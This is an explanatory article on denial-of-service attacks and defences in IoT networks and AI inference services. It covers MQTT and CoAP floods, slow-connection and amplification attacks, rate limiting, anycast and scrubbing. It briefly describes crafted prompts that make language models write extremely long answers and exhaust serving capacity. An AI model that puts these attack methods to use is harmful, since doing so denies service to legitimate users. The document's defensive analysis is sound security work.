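# Denial-of-service defences in IoT networks and AI inference services: do rate limiting and redundancy transfer?

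## What is a denial-of-service attack, and what runs out in an IoT network and in an AI service?

A denial-of-service (DoS) attack makes a service unavailable to its legitimate users, or too slow to be useful. An attacker can do this without breaking in, because every service depends on limited resources, such as network bandwidth, memory and processor time, and using up any one of them leaves little or nothing for everyone else. When the hostile traffic comes from many machines at once, the attack is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

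Engineers have spent decades developing defences for web servers, internet providers and the Internet of Things (IoT), the sensors, meters, cameras and other small devices that exchange data over a network. An AI inference service, a data centre that runs a trained language model and answers customers' prompts, is a newer target, and most of the defences predate it. Whether they still work there depends largely on what an attacker can exhaust in each system and how much money or effort that takes.

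Handley and Rescorla (2006), in *Internet Denial-of-Service Considerations*, a memo for the Internet Architecture Board, list what can run out on any computer: memory, processor cycles, disk space, running processes and simultaneous connections. Processor time becomes available again as soon as the attack stops, but a full disk stays full until something clears it. The connection limit is often a number that an administrator sets in a configuration file. A low limit is easier for an attacker to exhaust, but setting it too high risks a crash. They also concede that, in principle, nobody can tell a sufficiently subtle attack from a flash crowd, which is a sudden rush of genuine visitors. Since no defence can prevent every attack, the realistic aim is to make attacks harder.

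### Floods, expensive requests and slow requests

A flood sends a target more messages than it can handle, though each message may be ordinary. In the best-known example, the SYN flood, the attacker asks a server to open many connections and never completes any of them. The server sets aside a little memory for each half-open connection, and once that memory is full, it turns away genuine users. Floods can also do more damage than their size suggests, because many systems get less done the more overloaded they are. Handley and Rescorla describe machines that spend so much time registering the arrival of packets that they have little left for processing them. A prompt flood is a flood in which the messages are prompts to a language model.

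An attacker can overload a target with only a few messages if each one forces it to do an unusual amount of work. On a conventional server, such a message might be a packet that the server can discard only after a compute-intensive cryptographic check. On a model service, it is a prompt that uses far more computation or memory than its length suggests, and sending such prompts is a compute-exhaustion attack. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found prompts that lead language models to write extremely long answers, and tested them on a private server with 16 AI accelerators. At worst, five such prompts a minute cut the server's throughput to 1% of normal. Commercial services typically allow about ten requests a minute, so an attacker could send prompts at this rate without reaching the limit.

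A slow request keeps a connection open while doing almost nothing with it. In *SlowITe, a Novel Denial of Service Attack Affecting MQTT*, Vaccari, Aiello and Cambiaso (2020) attacked several IoT message servers from a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. One of the servers, Mosquitto, accepts around 1,024 connections by default. The attack took up all the available connections and left them idle, so legitimate clients could not connect. It used negligible bandwidth, processing power and memory on the server, so an operator monitoring only those measures would have seen nothing wrong.

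Some attacks target the victim's budget. If a small website's hosting contract covers a fixed amount of traffic per day, an attacker can take the site offline by using up the allowance. If the customer pays by volume, the attack increases the bill instead. Handley and Rescorla called this second case a financial denial of service. In cloud and AI services it is called denial of wallet, and it can succeed even if the service never stops.

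### What runs out in an IoT network

Many IoT devices have far less memory than a laptop. *Terminology for Constrained-Node Networks* (Bormann, 2026), a draft revision of the vocabulary that internet engineers use for such hardware, sorts these "constrained devices" into classes by memory. A Class 1 device has about 10 kibibytes of working memory and about 100 kibibytes for its program. The smallest machine in the draft's laptop class has roughly 400,000 times as much working memory. Class 0 devices have even less memory than Class 1 devices, and most of them cannot communicate securely with the internet on their own. They rely on a gateway, a larger machine that passes traffic between the devices and the internet.

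Two protocols are common in attacks on these networks. One is MQTT, in which a device connects to a central server, the broker, and publishes its readings under a topic name. The broker forwards each reading to every client subscribed to that topic (Banks, Briggs et al., *MQTT Version 5.0*, 2019).

CoAP has no central broker. *The Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP)* (Shelby, Hartke and Bormann, 2014) simplifies the web's request-and-response pattern for small devices. CoAP normally runs over UDP, which sends individual packets without first setting up a connection.

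The radio link is often the bottleneck. Shelby and colleagues give a typical throughput of tens of kilobits per second for the networks they had in mind, and IEEE 802.15.4, a common radio standard, limits each packet to 127 bytes. At 50 kilobits per second, about fifty full-size packets a second fill such a link, and any phone can send that many.

An attacker can exhaust a device's memory almost as easily. Because packets are so small, a long message has to be split into fragments, and the receiver must store them until the last one arrives. Garcia-Morchon (2019), in *IoT Security*, warns that attackers can exploit this to fill the device's memory with incomplete messages. Battery drain is a worse problem because, unlike processor time, the charge does not return when the attack stops. Some low-power networks let a sensor run for years on a single coin cell, and every packet the sensor has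 to receive and examine shortens that life. Garcia-Morchon notes that many of these devices work unattended, so the owner may not notice an attack until the service has stopped working.

Every message in an MQTT network passes through the broker, which Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Cybersecurity Threats and Defense Mechanisms in IoT Networks*, identify as a single point of failure. The broker has far more memory and bandwidth than the sensors, but if its connection slots run out, even working devices on an uncongested radio link cannot deliver their readings.

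IoT devices can also be used to attack others. The Mirai botnet (a botnet is a set of hijacked machines under one attacker's control) consisted of devices with well-known or easily guessed passwords, and its operators used them for a large DDoS attack. An attacker can also use a device without controlling it, by sending it small requests that carry the victim's address as the sender. The device then sends its larger replies to the victim. Dao and colleagues list CoAP among the protocols open to this kind of amplification.

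### What runs out on the way through an AI service

A prompt first reaches the service's gateway, which checks the customer's account and counts the request against its limits. The serving framework, the software behind the gateway, handles admission, scheduling, memory and output, according to *LLM-Emu* (2026). Much like any web server, the gateway can run out of connections, bandwidth and ordinary processor time. The customer's quota can also run out. Someone with a stolen account key can use it up and so lock the real customer out.

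A scheduler then assigns the prompt to one of the service's GPU instances, each of which hosts a copy of the model. If that instance is busy, the prompt waits in a queue. Delay becomes serious here well before anything is strictly full. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vesta*, their account of a scheduler developed at Tencent, use the textbook formula for a single queue:

$$W_q = \frac{1}{\mu}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

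Here $W_q$ is the average wait, $\mu$ is the number of requests the server can finish per second, and $\rho$ is its utilisation, the fraction of time it is busy. At 50% utilisation, the average wait equals the time it takes to serve one request. At 90% it is nine times as long, and at 99% it is 99 times as long. These multiples are only a guide, because a real GPU serves many requests together. But the wait still rises steeply as utilisation nears 100%, so an attacker can make a busy service unusably slow by adding a few per cent to its load.

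Once the prompt leaves the queue, prefill begins. The GPU reads the whole prompt and produces the first model token of the answer. A model token is the piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes in one step. Prefill mainly uses the GPU's capacity for arithmetic. The work of relating the prompt's tokens to one another grows with the square of the prompt's length, so doubling a long prompt can more than double the total work. The time to first token (TTFT) is the wait between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. As *ServeCast* (2026) points out, it includes both the queue and the prefill, and a delay at either stage looks the same to users.

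In the decode phase, the model writes the rest of the answer one model token at a time. With continuous batching, a GPU does this for many requests at once. Each step advances all of them by one token, and between steps new requests can join and finished ones leave. Decode depends less on arithmetic than on how fast the GPU can move data in and out of its memory, as *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) explains. Operators also set a fixed limit on the number of requests in a batch, partly to avoid running out of memory, according to *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026).

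That bound resembles the broker's connection limit, but a running prompt also slows down the other prompts in its batch, whereas an idle MQTT connection takes up little more than a slot. In *Asymptotic Optimality of $c\mu$-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint*, Li, Wang and Si (2026) timed batches on an NVIDIA H800 GPU and found that step time rises almost linearly with the amount of stored data that the step has to read. By their figures, a single request with 64,000 tokens in memory adds about 2.6 milliseconds to every step for the whole batch, on top of a fixed 7.8. A prompt that provokes an endless answer is therefore expensive to serve and delays the other requests.

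The KV cache is the GPU memory that holds a request's intermediate results while it runs. It fills during prefill and then grows with every token the model writes. Zou and colleagues report that one request of 64,000 tokens takes up 10 gigabytes on Tencent's Hy3 model, so eight need 80. The scheduler cannot reserve the right amount because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. When memory runs short, the framework may have to interrupt running requests and later either recompute their cache or copy it back from slower memory. Both take time without producing new text. Li, Wang and Si cite earlier research in which a scheduler that admitted requests whenever memory was free caused repeated evictions and lost throughput. Handley and Rescorla described the same pattern in overloaded servers twenty years earlier.

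When the answer is complete, the request leaves the batch and releases its memory. Many services keep a copy of the cache elsewhere, because the next prompt in a conversation usually repeats the previous one and adds to it. In Tencent's records of AI agents, 80.6% of requests could reuse the cache for at least 90% of their prompt. Space for the copies is limited too, and a prompt that matches none of them needs the full prefill. Zou and colleagues found that reuse fell in the early morning, when many new sessions began, so requests needed more computation just as they became more frequent. An attacker who sent a flood of unrelated prompts would cause the same effect.

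### Three defences and four assumptions

Handley and Rescorla argue that the only real defences against exhaustion are massive overcapacity and treating attackers worse than everybody else. Redundancy provides overcapacity through spare or duplicate servers, sites, links or providers, beyond what normal use needs. Rate limiting is the usual way to treat sources differently. Defenders refuse or delay requests from a source that exceeds a set rate. They often use a token bucket for this, a counter of credits that requests use up and that refills at a fixed pace. Traffic shaping queues accepted requests and releases them at a controlled rate and in a chosen order. For example, a gateway might accept a burst of 200 sensor reports and pass them on to a slow link at 20 a second, alarms first.

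A rough inequality shows what these defences take for granted. Suppose that a service has capacity $C$ per second and that its legitimate users need $L$ of it. An attacker holds $k$ identities, which may be addresses, devices or accounts, and the limiter allows each of them $r$ requests per second. Serving one of the attacker's requests costs $c$, refusing one costs $f$, and the attacker sends $A$ requests per second in total, more than the limiter lets through. The service keeps up as long as

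$$L + k\,r\,c + (A - k\,r)\,f \le C.$$

Slow attacks fit the same inequality if resource use is measured in connection-seconds, where one unit is a connection held for one second. The classic defences rely on the assumptions that $c$ is close to the resource use of an ordinary request, that $f$ is tiny by comparison, that $k$ is small, and that the defender can raise $C$ faster than the attacker can raise the load. A defence transfers from IoT networks to AI services to the extent that these assumptions hold for AI services.

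In much IoT traffic, each request takes roughly the same amount of work to handle, because sensor readings are short and packet size has a hard limit. A secure handshake is an exception, since it can take a small device far more work than a reading does. Prompts to an AI service differ widely in length, and the length of the answer is unknown when the prompt arrives, so a rate limiter that only counts prompts does not cap the work they cause.

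Refusing a request uses few resources when the defender can decide quickly. A server can drop a packet with very little work unless it must first run a demanding check on it. A battery-powered sensor uses charge even when it is only listening, so the gateway has to block unwanted traffic before it reaches the sensor. An AI service can reject a prompt without using a GPU if it bases the decision only on the account. If it needs a second model to judge the prompt, it loses much of that saving in computation.

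Before botnets, attackers had fewer genuine identities to use. Defenders could expose forged addresses by making each sender prove that it was at the address it gave. A hijacked camera passes this test because its address is genuine. Dao and colleagues cite forecasts of more than 30 billion connected IoT devices by 2030, so the potential supply of such addresses is large. AI services usually identify customers by account. Accounts may be harder to collect in bulk than hijacked cameras, but that depends on how freely the provider issues them and how well customers guard their keys.

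Handley and Rescorla's first line of defence is to build enough capacity for the largest legitimate peak one can foresee. Sensors will not gain capacity to meet an attack. Bormann observes that makers of small devices tend to use improvements in chips to lower cost and power consumption, and much less to add computing power. An IoT operator therefore adds capacity at the broker or in the cloud, where ordinary servers are easy to rent. An AI provider has to find free GPUs, and a new instance cannot answer prompts until it has loaded the model.

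## How do rate limiting and traffic shaping protect IoT networks, and where do they fail?

Adding capacity takes time and money. A rate limiter works within a network's existing capacity by capping how much of it each source may use. Most rate limiters are token buckets.

### The token bucket and the shaper

A token bucket holds at most $b$ credits and gains $r$ credits per second until it is full. Each request uses up one credit, and the limiter refuses any request that arrives when no credit is left. At the start of any interval of $t$ seconds the bucket holds at most $b$ credits, and during the interval it gains at most $r\,t$. The number of requests that pass, $N(t)$, therefore obeys

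$$N(t) \le b + r\,t.$$

With $r = 5$ and $b = 20$, a source that has been quiet for a while can send 20 requests at once, but no more than 70 in ten seconds. Over an hour the maximum is 18,020, so the refill rate matters far more than the bucket size. The limiter stores only two numbers per source, the credits left and the time of the last update, so it can refuse a request with little work.

A traffic shaper delays excess requests instead of refusing them. If $n$ requests arrive at once at an empty shaper that releases $r$ per second, the last one waits about $n/r$ seconds, or ten seconds in the earlier example of 200 sensor reports. Delaying reports suits battery-powered sensors because a sensor usually has to retransmit a refused report.

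The advantage disappears in a long attack. If requests arrive at a rate $a$ greater than the release rate $r$, the queue grows by $a - r$ every second until its memory is full, and then the shaper has to refuse requests too. Any request it still accepts waits behind a full queue. With room for 1,000 messages and a release rate of 20 a second, every sensor's messages are delayed by 50 seconds. Separate queues for alarms and routine readings help, as long as the attacker cannot label hostile messages as alarms.

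Suppose a broker allows each address to open 5 connections a second. An infected camera that attempts 1,000 a second gets only 5, which adds little load to the broker. But 100,000 infected devices can each stay within the limit and together open 500,000 connections a second. The operator sets $r$ in the inequality from the previous section, but the attacker sets $k$, the number of identities.

Capping total connections can keep a broker running during a flood, but it can also shut out most genuine devices. Suppose a broker can handle 10,000 new connections a second and refuses the rest at random. If it receives about 500,000 attempts a second, including 1,000 from its own devices, only about 20 of those 1,000 get through. To admit more of them, the broker needs a way to tell its own devices from the others.

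### Limits on the device and at the gateway

Some limits are part of the device's own software. The basic scheme for CoAP, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, lets a device have only one exchange in progress at a time, as summarised in the IETF's *CoAP Simple Congestion Control/Advanced*. If no acknowledgement arrives, the device tries again, doubling the wait each time. With the default values that Shelby and colleagues give, it sends its fourth and last repeat at most 45 seconds after the first attempt, and gives up after at most 93 seconds. An overloaded server therefore receives at most five copies of a message. The standard also forbids device makers from allowing more parallel exchanges unless they have another safe way to control congestion.

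These rules prevent uncompromised devices from making an overload worse, but they don't stop a hijacked device, because whoever controls its software can ignore them.

A gateway can enforce limits without the device's cooperation. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) describes how manufacturers can tell the gateway what to enforce. The device gives the local network the web address of a file in which the manufacturer lists the machines the device needs to communicate with. The network's management system downloads the file and turns the list into filtering rules for a router or switch. The specification gives the example of a light bulb that needs to reach only one online control service.

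An infected bulb behind such a filter could not flood a stranger's website, but it could still flood its own control service, because the specification governs access, not traffic rates. Lear and colleagues mention quality of service only as a possible extension. They also describe the manufacturer's rules as suggestions that the local administrator may override, and they present the scheme mainly as a way to protect devices, with less protection against hostile ones. Tagliaro, Komsic and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Large-Scale Security Analysis of Real-World Backend Deployments Speaking IoT-Focused Protocols* that the descriptions were not yet in use.

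Several recent proposals combine defences at the gateway, but the evidence for them is thin. *How To Mitigate And Defend Against DDoS Attacks In IoT Devices* (Leigha, Comlekcioglu and Bezanilla, 2025) proposes giving devices private addresses that the internet cannot reach, grouping the devices into segments by type, and applying filters, rate limits and traffic shaping at the edge of each segment. The design is theoretical, and even simulation is left to future work, so nobody can say how much protection the rate limits would add to that of the private addresses. *Cyber Attack Mitigation Framework for Denial of Service (DoS) Attacks* (Khurshid, Noor and Rashid, 2025) divides the filtering of SYN floods among three layers: simple firewall rules near the devices, statistical analysis on nearby servers, and a final inspection in the cloud. It uses simulated attack traffic.

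A fixed limit also works poorly across different IoT devices, because a normal rate for a heart monitor would be a flood from a thermometer. Khatun (2026), in *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT*, trained a small neural network to recognise MQTT and UDP floods in healthcare networks and filtered the offending devices with a threshold that adjusts to the traffic. The detector ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, so a cheap gateway has enough computing power to run it. However, the flood data came from network simulators, and real hospital traffic is likely to be less regular.

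### Limits at the broker

An MQTT broker can limit how many clients connect, how large their messages are and how many messages it stores. The MQTT 5 standard adds flow control, which lets a receiver cap the number of messages it has yet to acknowledge. The cap does not cover MQTT's simplest delivery mode, in which the sender expects no acknowledgement.

Brokers often come with these limits set very high or switched off. Morelli, Vaccari and colleagues (2021), in *DoS Attacks in Available MQTT Implementations*, attacked three open-source brokers, Mosquitto, VerneMQ and EMQ X, in their default configurations. The defaults differed widely:

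| Default limit | Mosquitto 1.6.9 | VerneMQ 1.11.0 | EMQ X 4.1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Only the operating system's limit | 10,000 | 1,024,000 |
| Message size | Only the protocol's limit, about 250 MB | Only the protocol's limit | 1 MB |
| Stored messages per client | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The main attack sent many large messages on different topics. A broker stores messages for subscribers that have lost their connection, so the attacker's messages accumulate in its memory. Mosquitto stores at most 100 messages for each absent subscriber, but at 250 MB each they take up 25 GB. EMQ X stores up to 1,000, but at 1 MB each they take up only 1 GB.

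In tests by Morelli and colleagues, a single malicious client filled Mosquitto's memory, and the operating system then shut the broker down. VerneMQ and EMQ X failed only when several clients attacked at once, and EMQ X took much longer to fail because of its size limit. VerneMQ also writes messages to disk by default, so the attack could fill the disk as well. Mosquitto can limit the total size of stored messages, but the default is unlimited.

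EMQ X did worst in a separate test of processor use. The researchers ran up to 400 simultaneous publishers alongside 400 subscribers that had connected and then left. With 250 or more publishers, EMQ X's processor use averaged above 80%, and it peaked at 93%. Processor use rose by at most 7.75% on Mosquitto and 14.4% on VerneMQ. An operator who picks a broker for its resistance to one kind of exhaustion may therefore be more exposed to another. New protocol features can also add weaknesses. The Italian research institute FBK (2022) reported that an intern studying how MQTT 5's new features could be used for denial of service had notified eight broker projects of seven possible security issues.

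A broker can also become useless without failing. Sousa, Venâncio and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Communication Protocol*, built a simulated smart home around Mosquitto and attacked it with 3,000 simultaneous clients that tried to publish 100,000 messages. The broker kept running, but the delay for the home's own messages rose from 6 to 8 milliseconds to over 60 seconds. The first message after the attack began took 67.3 seconds, the next 66.4, and each later one about a second less than the one before. If the test script published once a second, this pattern means the broker held these messages and delivered them almost together. Sousa and colleagues recommend limiting packet size and the volume of data in transit, but did not test these limits. A packet size limit alone would do little against a flood of small messages.

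Rate limiting can't stop an attack that needs only one message. In their 2022 scan, Tagliaro and colleagues found 10,627 public brokers running old versions of Mosquitto with a flaw that can crash them. Those brokers need a software update.

### Slow attacks that stay under the limit

A rate limiter counts new connections per second, while a broker runs out of open connections. If an attacker opens $\lambda$ connections a second and each lasts $T$ seconds, the number held open at any time is on average

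$$n = \lambda\,T.$$

The limiter caps the rate of new connections, $\lambda$, but in MQTT the client chooses how long each connection can stay open, $T$. When it connects, the client announces a keep-alive period, and the broker closes the connection only after one and a half times that period without a message. This lets sensors with little to report stay connected. In the SlowITe experiments, Vaccari and colleagues requested the longest period the protocol permits, 65,535 seconds, and the broker kept a silent connection open for more than 27 hours.

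Their Mosquitto server accepted 1,012 connections. If each connection lasts 27 hours, an attacker can keep the server full by opening about one every 97 seconds, which no practical rate limit would block. With the common keep-alive of 60 seconds, each connection lasts 90 seconds, so the attacker has to open about 11 a second. A limit of 5 new connections a second per device would then hold one device to 450 connections, but three devices could still fill the server.

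Raising the number of connections a broker accepts does not help much. VerneMQ accepted about 10,000 in the same experiments, and the attack still succeeded within seconds, using about 450 kilobits per second. All four brokers that Vaccari and colleagues tested failed with their default settings.

Morelli and colleagues recommend countering this attack with a Mosquitto setting that overrides excessive keep-alive periods for MQTT 5 clients. This works if the attacker's connections stay silent. But *SlowTT* (2020), a follow-up to SlowITe, describes an attack that sends a "ping" on each connection before it times out, as a normal sensor does. A shorter keep-alive period would only make the attacker ping more often. In a 20-minute test, the attack held 1,016 connections with one ping a minute each and used only 43 kilobits per second in total. It also worked over encrypted connections and with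 MQTT 5.

A limit on open connections per address is more useful here than a limit on new ones. If each address could hold ten, the attacker would need about 100 addresses to fill the same broker. *SlowTT* also suggests closing connections that carry no readings or subscriptions for some time. But some legitimate devices also stay connected without sending readings. A fire alarm may have nothing to report for years, and closing its connection could do the harm the attacker intended. An attacker could also publish an occasional false reading to seem active.

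Passwords work better than either measure because the attack in *SlowTT* cannot open connections without valid credentials, but few operators use them. Of the 251,382 public MQTT brokers that Tagliaro and colleagues reached in 2022, only 4.8% responded in a way that indicated password login.

Rate limiting protects passwords well because guessing one takes many attempts. The Mosquitto broker does not limit failed logins, and Sousa and colleagues found a four-character password in about an hour. With a limit of one guess a second, trying all 1.68 million four-character combinations of lowercase letters and digits would take 19 days. An attacker can get around a limit on failures per address by dividing the guesses among many machines, while a limit per account lets anyone lock a device out by entering wrong passwords in its name.

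### Forged addresses and amplification

MQTT normally runs over TCP, which requires the sender to complete a handshake before sending anything else. An attacker who forges the sender's address never receives the server's half of the handshake. CoAP usually runs over UDP, which has no handshake, so a server that does not use a security protocol has to trust the sender's address.

Spoofing source addresses defeats a per-address token bucket in two ways. The attacker can put a new address on every packet, so that each one starts with a full bucket, or use a genuine sensor's address until its tokens are gone, after which the limiter rejects the sensor's own messages.

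Forged addresses also make amplification possible. The amplification factor is the amount of data sent to the victim divided by the amount the attacker sent. Tagliaro and colleagues tested 85,957 CoAP servers and found that 30% had a particular amplification flaw. These servers had an average amplification factor of 2.4 and a maximum of about 8.5. Some older internet protocols amplify far more, but a small factor can be enough to overwhelm a sensor on a slow radio link.

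The amplification factor can grow because one CoAP request may produce many replies. A client can subscribe to a sensor's future readings, and a request to a group can reach many devices at once. If each reply is $c$ times as large as the request, and $m$ servers send $n$ replies each, the factor is $c\,n\,m$. With $c = 2$, $n = 100$ and $m = 20$, it is 4,000. *Amplification Attacks Using the Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP)* (Preuß Mattsson, Selander and Amsüss, 2025) derives this product from theoretical examples, not measurements.

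They also explain that a bandwidth limit on each server is not enough, because a server cannot detect how many others the attacker is using. Even if every server with the flaw Tagliaro and colleagues found sent no more than 10 kilobits per second to any one address, nearly 26,000 of them could together send a victim about 260 megabits per second.

A better defence is to check the client's address before sending a large reply. Preuß Mattsson and Selander (2022), in *Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP)*, specify an "Echo" option that does this. The server sends a short value to the address on the request, and the client must send it back. Someone who forged the address never sees the value and so cannot return it. The check adds a round trip, which uses some of a battery-powered client's energy, and it does not stop hijacked devices. It also works poorly for group requests unless the number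 of replying servers is known.

Most of CoAP's rules on amplification are recommendations, and they do not define how large an amplification factor is too large. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues contrast this with QUIC, a newer transport protocol for the web, which forbids an endpoint from sending an unverified address more than three times the data it has received from that address. They consider QUIC's limit the best current practice for machines that are not severely short of resources.

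### Shared addresses and full links

Per-address limits also restrict legitimate users who share an address. Many homes, factories and mobile networks put all their devices behind a single public address. If a factory's 2,000 sensors all reconnect after a power cut, a limit of 5 connections a second keeps the last sensor waiting nearly seven minutes, even if no sensor wastes an attempt. A bucket of 2,000 credits would admit them all at once, but giving every address a bucket that size would also let each infected camera open 2,000 connections at once.

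An operator who knows the factory can give its address a larger allowance. This is often realistic in IoT networks, because the set of legitimate clients is small and changes slowly. The brokers that Tagliaro and colleagues examined averaged fewer than 12 connected clients, although one had 33,134. The operator of a typical broker could list every permitted client and refuse all others, which would protect the broker better than any choice of $r$ and $b$.

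A filter at a site's gateway, however accurate, cannot stop a flood from filling the site's internet connection. If the connection carries 20 megabits per second and an attacker sends 100, the gateway can discard every hostile packet it receives, but most of the genuine traffic will have been lost before reaching it. Only the internet provider, at the other end of the connection, can discard the flood before it fills the connection.

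Limits that far upstream tend to be crude, because the provider does not know which devices the site expects to hear from. Some networks limit all UDP traffic, and between 2% and 4% of terrestrial access networks block it completely, according to the IETF standard for running CoAP over TCP. These restrictions affect ordinary CoAP messages, which normally use UDP, as well as attack traffic. The standard was written mainly to address this problem. It lets CoAP devices use TCP instead, but this requires more complicated software on the device.

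### Attacks that keep a device awake

Low-power sensors save energy by switching off their radios most of the time. In a denial-of-sleep attack, an attacker sends packets that keep the radio on and drain the sensor's small battery. The attacker can use mains power, so it doesn't face the same energy limit.

An illustrative sensor with a 225 milliampere-hour coin cell draws 10 microamperes on average in normal use, so the cell lasts about two and a half years. With the radio on, the sensor draws 10 milliamperes, a thousand times as much, which would empty the cell in less than a day. If each unwanted packet keeps the radio on for 10 milliseconds, one packet a second adds 100 microamperes to the average draw and cuts the battery life to 85 days.

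A limit of one packet per second would be strict for a broker, but this sensor could accept only about one unwanted packet every 90 seconds to keep its loss of battery life below 10%. A rate limiter on the sensor would save little energy because the radio has to receive a packet before the software can reject it, so the gateway has to do the filtering.

The broker can undermine that protection by forwarding hostile messages as normal traffic. In a second attack, Morelli and colleagues published very large messages to connected clients. While a client was receiving a 255 MB message, the largest size supported, it could not receive anything else and one of its processor cores stayed busy. Encryption made processing take about ten times as long, and only the unencrypted setup received the largest messages. If a client with a persistent session disconnected to escape the message, the broker stored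 it and tried to deliver it again when the client reconnected.

Morelli and colleagues measured processor use, not battery life, but receiving a long message also keeps the radio on, which uses power. EMQ X's default message size limit of 1 MB greatly reduces the problem but does not remove it. A 1 MB message still takes at least 160 seconds to arrive over a radio link of 50 kilobits per second, so a broker that serves small sensors needs a limit closer to the size of their readings and commands.

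An attacker within radio range can bypass the broker and the gateway by transmitting directly to the sensor. The sensor can listen for shorter periods, or switch off its radio as soon as it sees that a packet is addressed to another device. But listening for shorter periods delays genuine commands, and the attacker can get past the address check by putting the sensor's own address on the packets.

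## When does redundant capacity absorb a botnet flood?

Someone upstream has to receive and discard the whole flood to protect a factory whose 20-megabit internet connection is much smaller than the attack. That takes more bandwidth than the attacker can fill. Few organisations own that much, so most rent or share it.

### Brokers, providers, anycast and scrubbing

An IoT operator can start by adding a second broker. If the first fails, devices reconnect to the second, provided their software has its address and both brokers hold the same subscriptions and stored messages. An attacker then needs twice the traffic to flood both. The extra capacity hardly helps against a slow attack. With the 27-hour timeout from the SlowITe experiments, an attacker could keep even ten Mosquitto brokers full by opening one new connection about every ten seconds.

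Using several providers protects a service against the failure of any one company. The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, works this way at its top level. *Anycast vs. DDoS* (Moura, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) explains that 12 organisations use different equipment to run the 13 root services, which are known by the letters A to M.

With anycast, many sites announce the same internet address, and routers send each user's packets to a site that is nearby in network terms. The users whose traffic reaches a site are its catchment. Anycast divides hostile traffic in the same way, so a hijacked camera in Brazil that attacks the shared address will probably reach a site in or near Brazil. The site it reaches depends on the camera's location rather than the attacker's preference.

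A scrubbing centre filters traffic for many customers. The provider announces a customer's addresses as its own, so packets for that customer reach the centre first. The centre discards the attack packets and forwards the rest, which is all the factory's 20-megabit connection has to carry. Moura and colleagues knew of no root operator that used such a service, probably because DNS queries differ so much from the web traffic that scrubbing centres mostly handle. Operators of MQTT brokers may have the same problem.

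### Why absorbing a flood is affordable

Dropping a packet takes very little processing. A router can drop everything sent to a port on which the customer runs no service, and it does not need to keep a record of who sent what. In the inequality from the first section, $f$, the amount of the scarce resource used to refuse a request, is therefore tiny if that resource is processor time or memory. It is not tiny if bandwidth is scarce, because a packet has already used the incoming link by the time the router drops it. A site that absorbs floods therefore needs very large incoming links, but it does not need enough servers to answer the flood.

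Sharing makes those links affordable. Suppose 1,000 companies each want protection against attacks of 1 terabit per second (Tbps). If each bought its own capacity, they would need 1,000 Tbps in total. But if each company is under attack for one hour a month, at random times, on average only one or two are under attack at once, and 10 Tbps of shared capacity would almost always be enough.

Real attacks do not come at random times, but a botnet that attacks 100 customers at once has to divide its traffic among them. The shared capacity therefore runs out only if several large botnets attack together or if a single botnet sends more traffic than it can absorb.

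Peak attack traffic can far exceed the average. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for more than 20% of the web, blocked 272.6 petabytes of network-layer attack traffic from July to September 2026, according to its *DDoS Threat Report 2026 Q3* (Cloudflare, 2026). That averages about 274 Gbps over the quarter, less than a thousandth of the company's stated capacity of 500 Tbps. Cloudflare keeps this capacity for attacks that can be a hundred times larger than the average and last less than a minute.

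Customers also share information, because Cloudflare can block a botnet for all of them once it has attacked one. In the third quarter of 2025, nearly 70% of the attacks that used web requests came from botnets that Cloudflare already knew (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025, *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*).

### Why total capacity is not enough

The largest flood on public record reached 31.4 Tbps. Spread evenly over 300 sites, it would send about 105 Gbps to each. If each site can take in 1.5 Tbps, roughly Cloudflare's average per city, the flood would use 7% of the capacity.

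Floods do not spread evenly, though, because infected devices cluster in particular countries and networks. If 5% of the same flood reaches one site, that site receives 1.57 Tbps and fails, while the network as a whole still has 93% of its capacity free. More generally, if site $i$ has spare capacity $C_i$ and receives a share $w_i$ of the attack, the largest attack that every site can survive is

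$$A_{\max} = \min_i \frac{C_i}{w_i}.$$

If the traffic is spread evenly over the 300 sites, $A_{\max}$ is 450 Tbps. If 5% of it reaches one site, $A_{\max}$ falls to 30 Tbps. Clustering on this scale is realistic, because 21.4% of the hostile web requests that Cloudflare blocked in the second quarter of 2026 came from Brazil.

The operator of an overloaded site can either withdraw the site's route from some or all neighbouring networks, or leave the route in place and let the site absorb the attack. Withdrawing the route moves both hostile and genuine traffic to other sites. Absorbing the attack harms users in the site's catchment but protects everyone else.

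Moura and colleagues work through the choice with a small model. Two small sites can each handle 1 unit of traffic, and a large site can handle 10. Two equally strong attackers, on different internet providers, both reach the first small site. There are four groups of users: one on each attacker's provider, one at the second small site and one at the large site. If the operator does nothing, the first two groups lose service as soon as the attackers together exceed 1 unit. The best response depends on the strength of the attack:

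| Strength of each attacker | Best response | User groups served |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None needed | 4 of 4 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Move one provider's traffic to the second small site | 4 of 4 |
| 1 to 5 | Close both small sites and send everything to the large one | 4 of 4 |
| 5 to 10 | Move one provider's traffic to the large site and let the first site absorb the rest | 3 of 4 |
| Above 10 | Change nothing and let the first site absorb the attack | 2 of 4 |

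Closing sites can improve the service during a moderate attack but would spread the damage during a very large one. But an operator whose links are full cannot measure how much traffic is failing to get through, and forged addresses hide where it comes from. Moura and colleagues therefore consider absorption a good default. *Anycast Agility* (2020) describes a more active defence for operators who know the load. They first determine whether the attack exceeds their total capacity. If it does, they sacrifice some sites to save the others; otherwise, they move traffic from overloaded sites to those with room.

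### The attack on the DNS root servers in 2015

A flood of queries hit most of the 13 root services for 160 minutes on 30 November 2015, and again for an hour the next day. Some received about 5 million queries a second, more than 100 times their normal load. Nobody has established who sent the queries or why. Moura and colleagues studied the event with data from about 9,000 small measuring devices around the world. The devices queried each service every four minutes, except the A service, which they queried every half hour.

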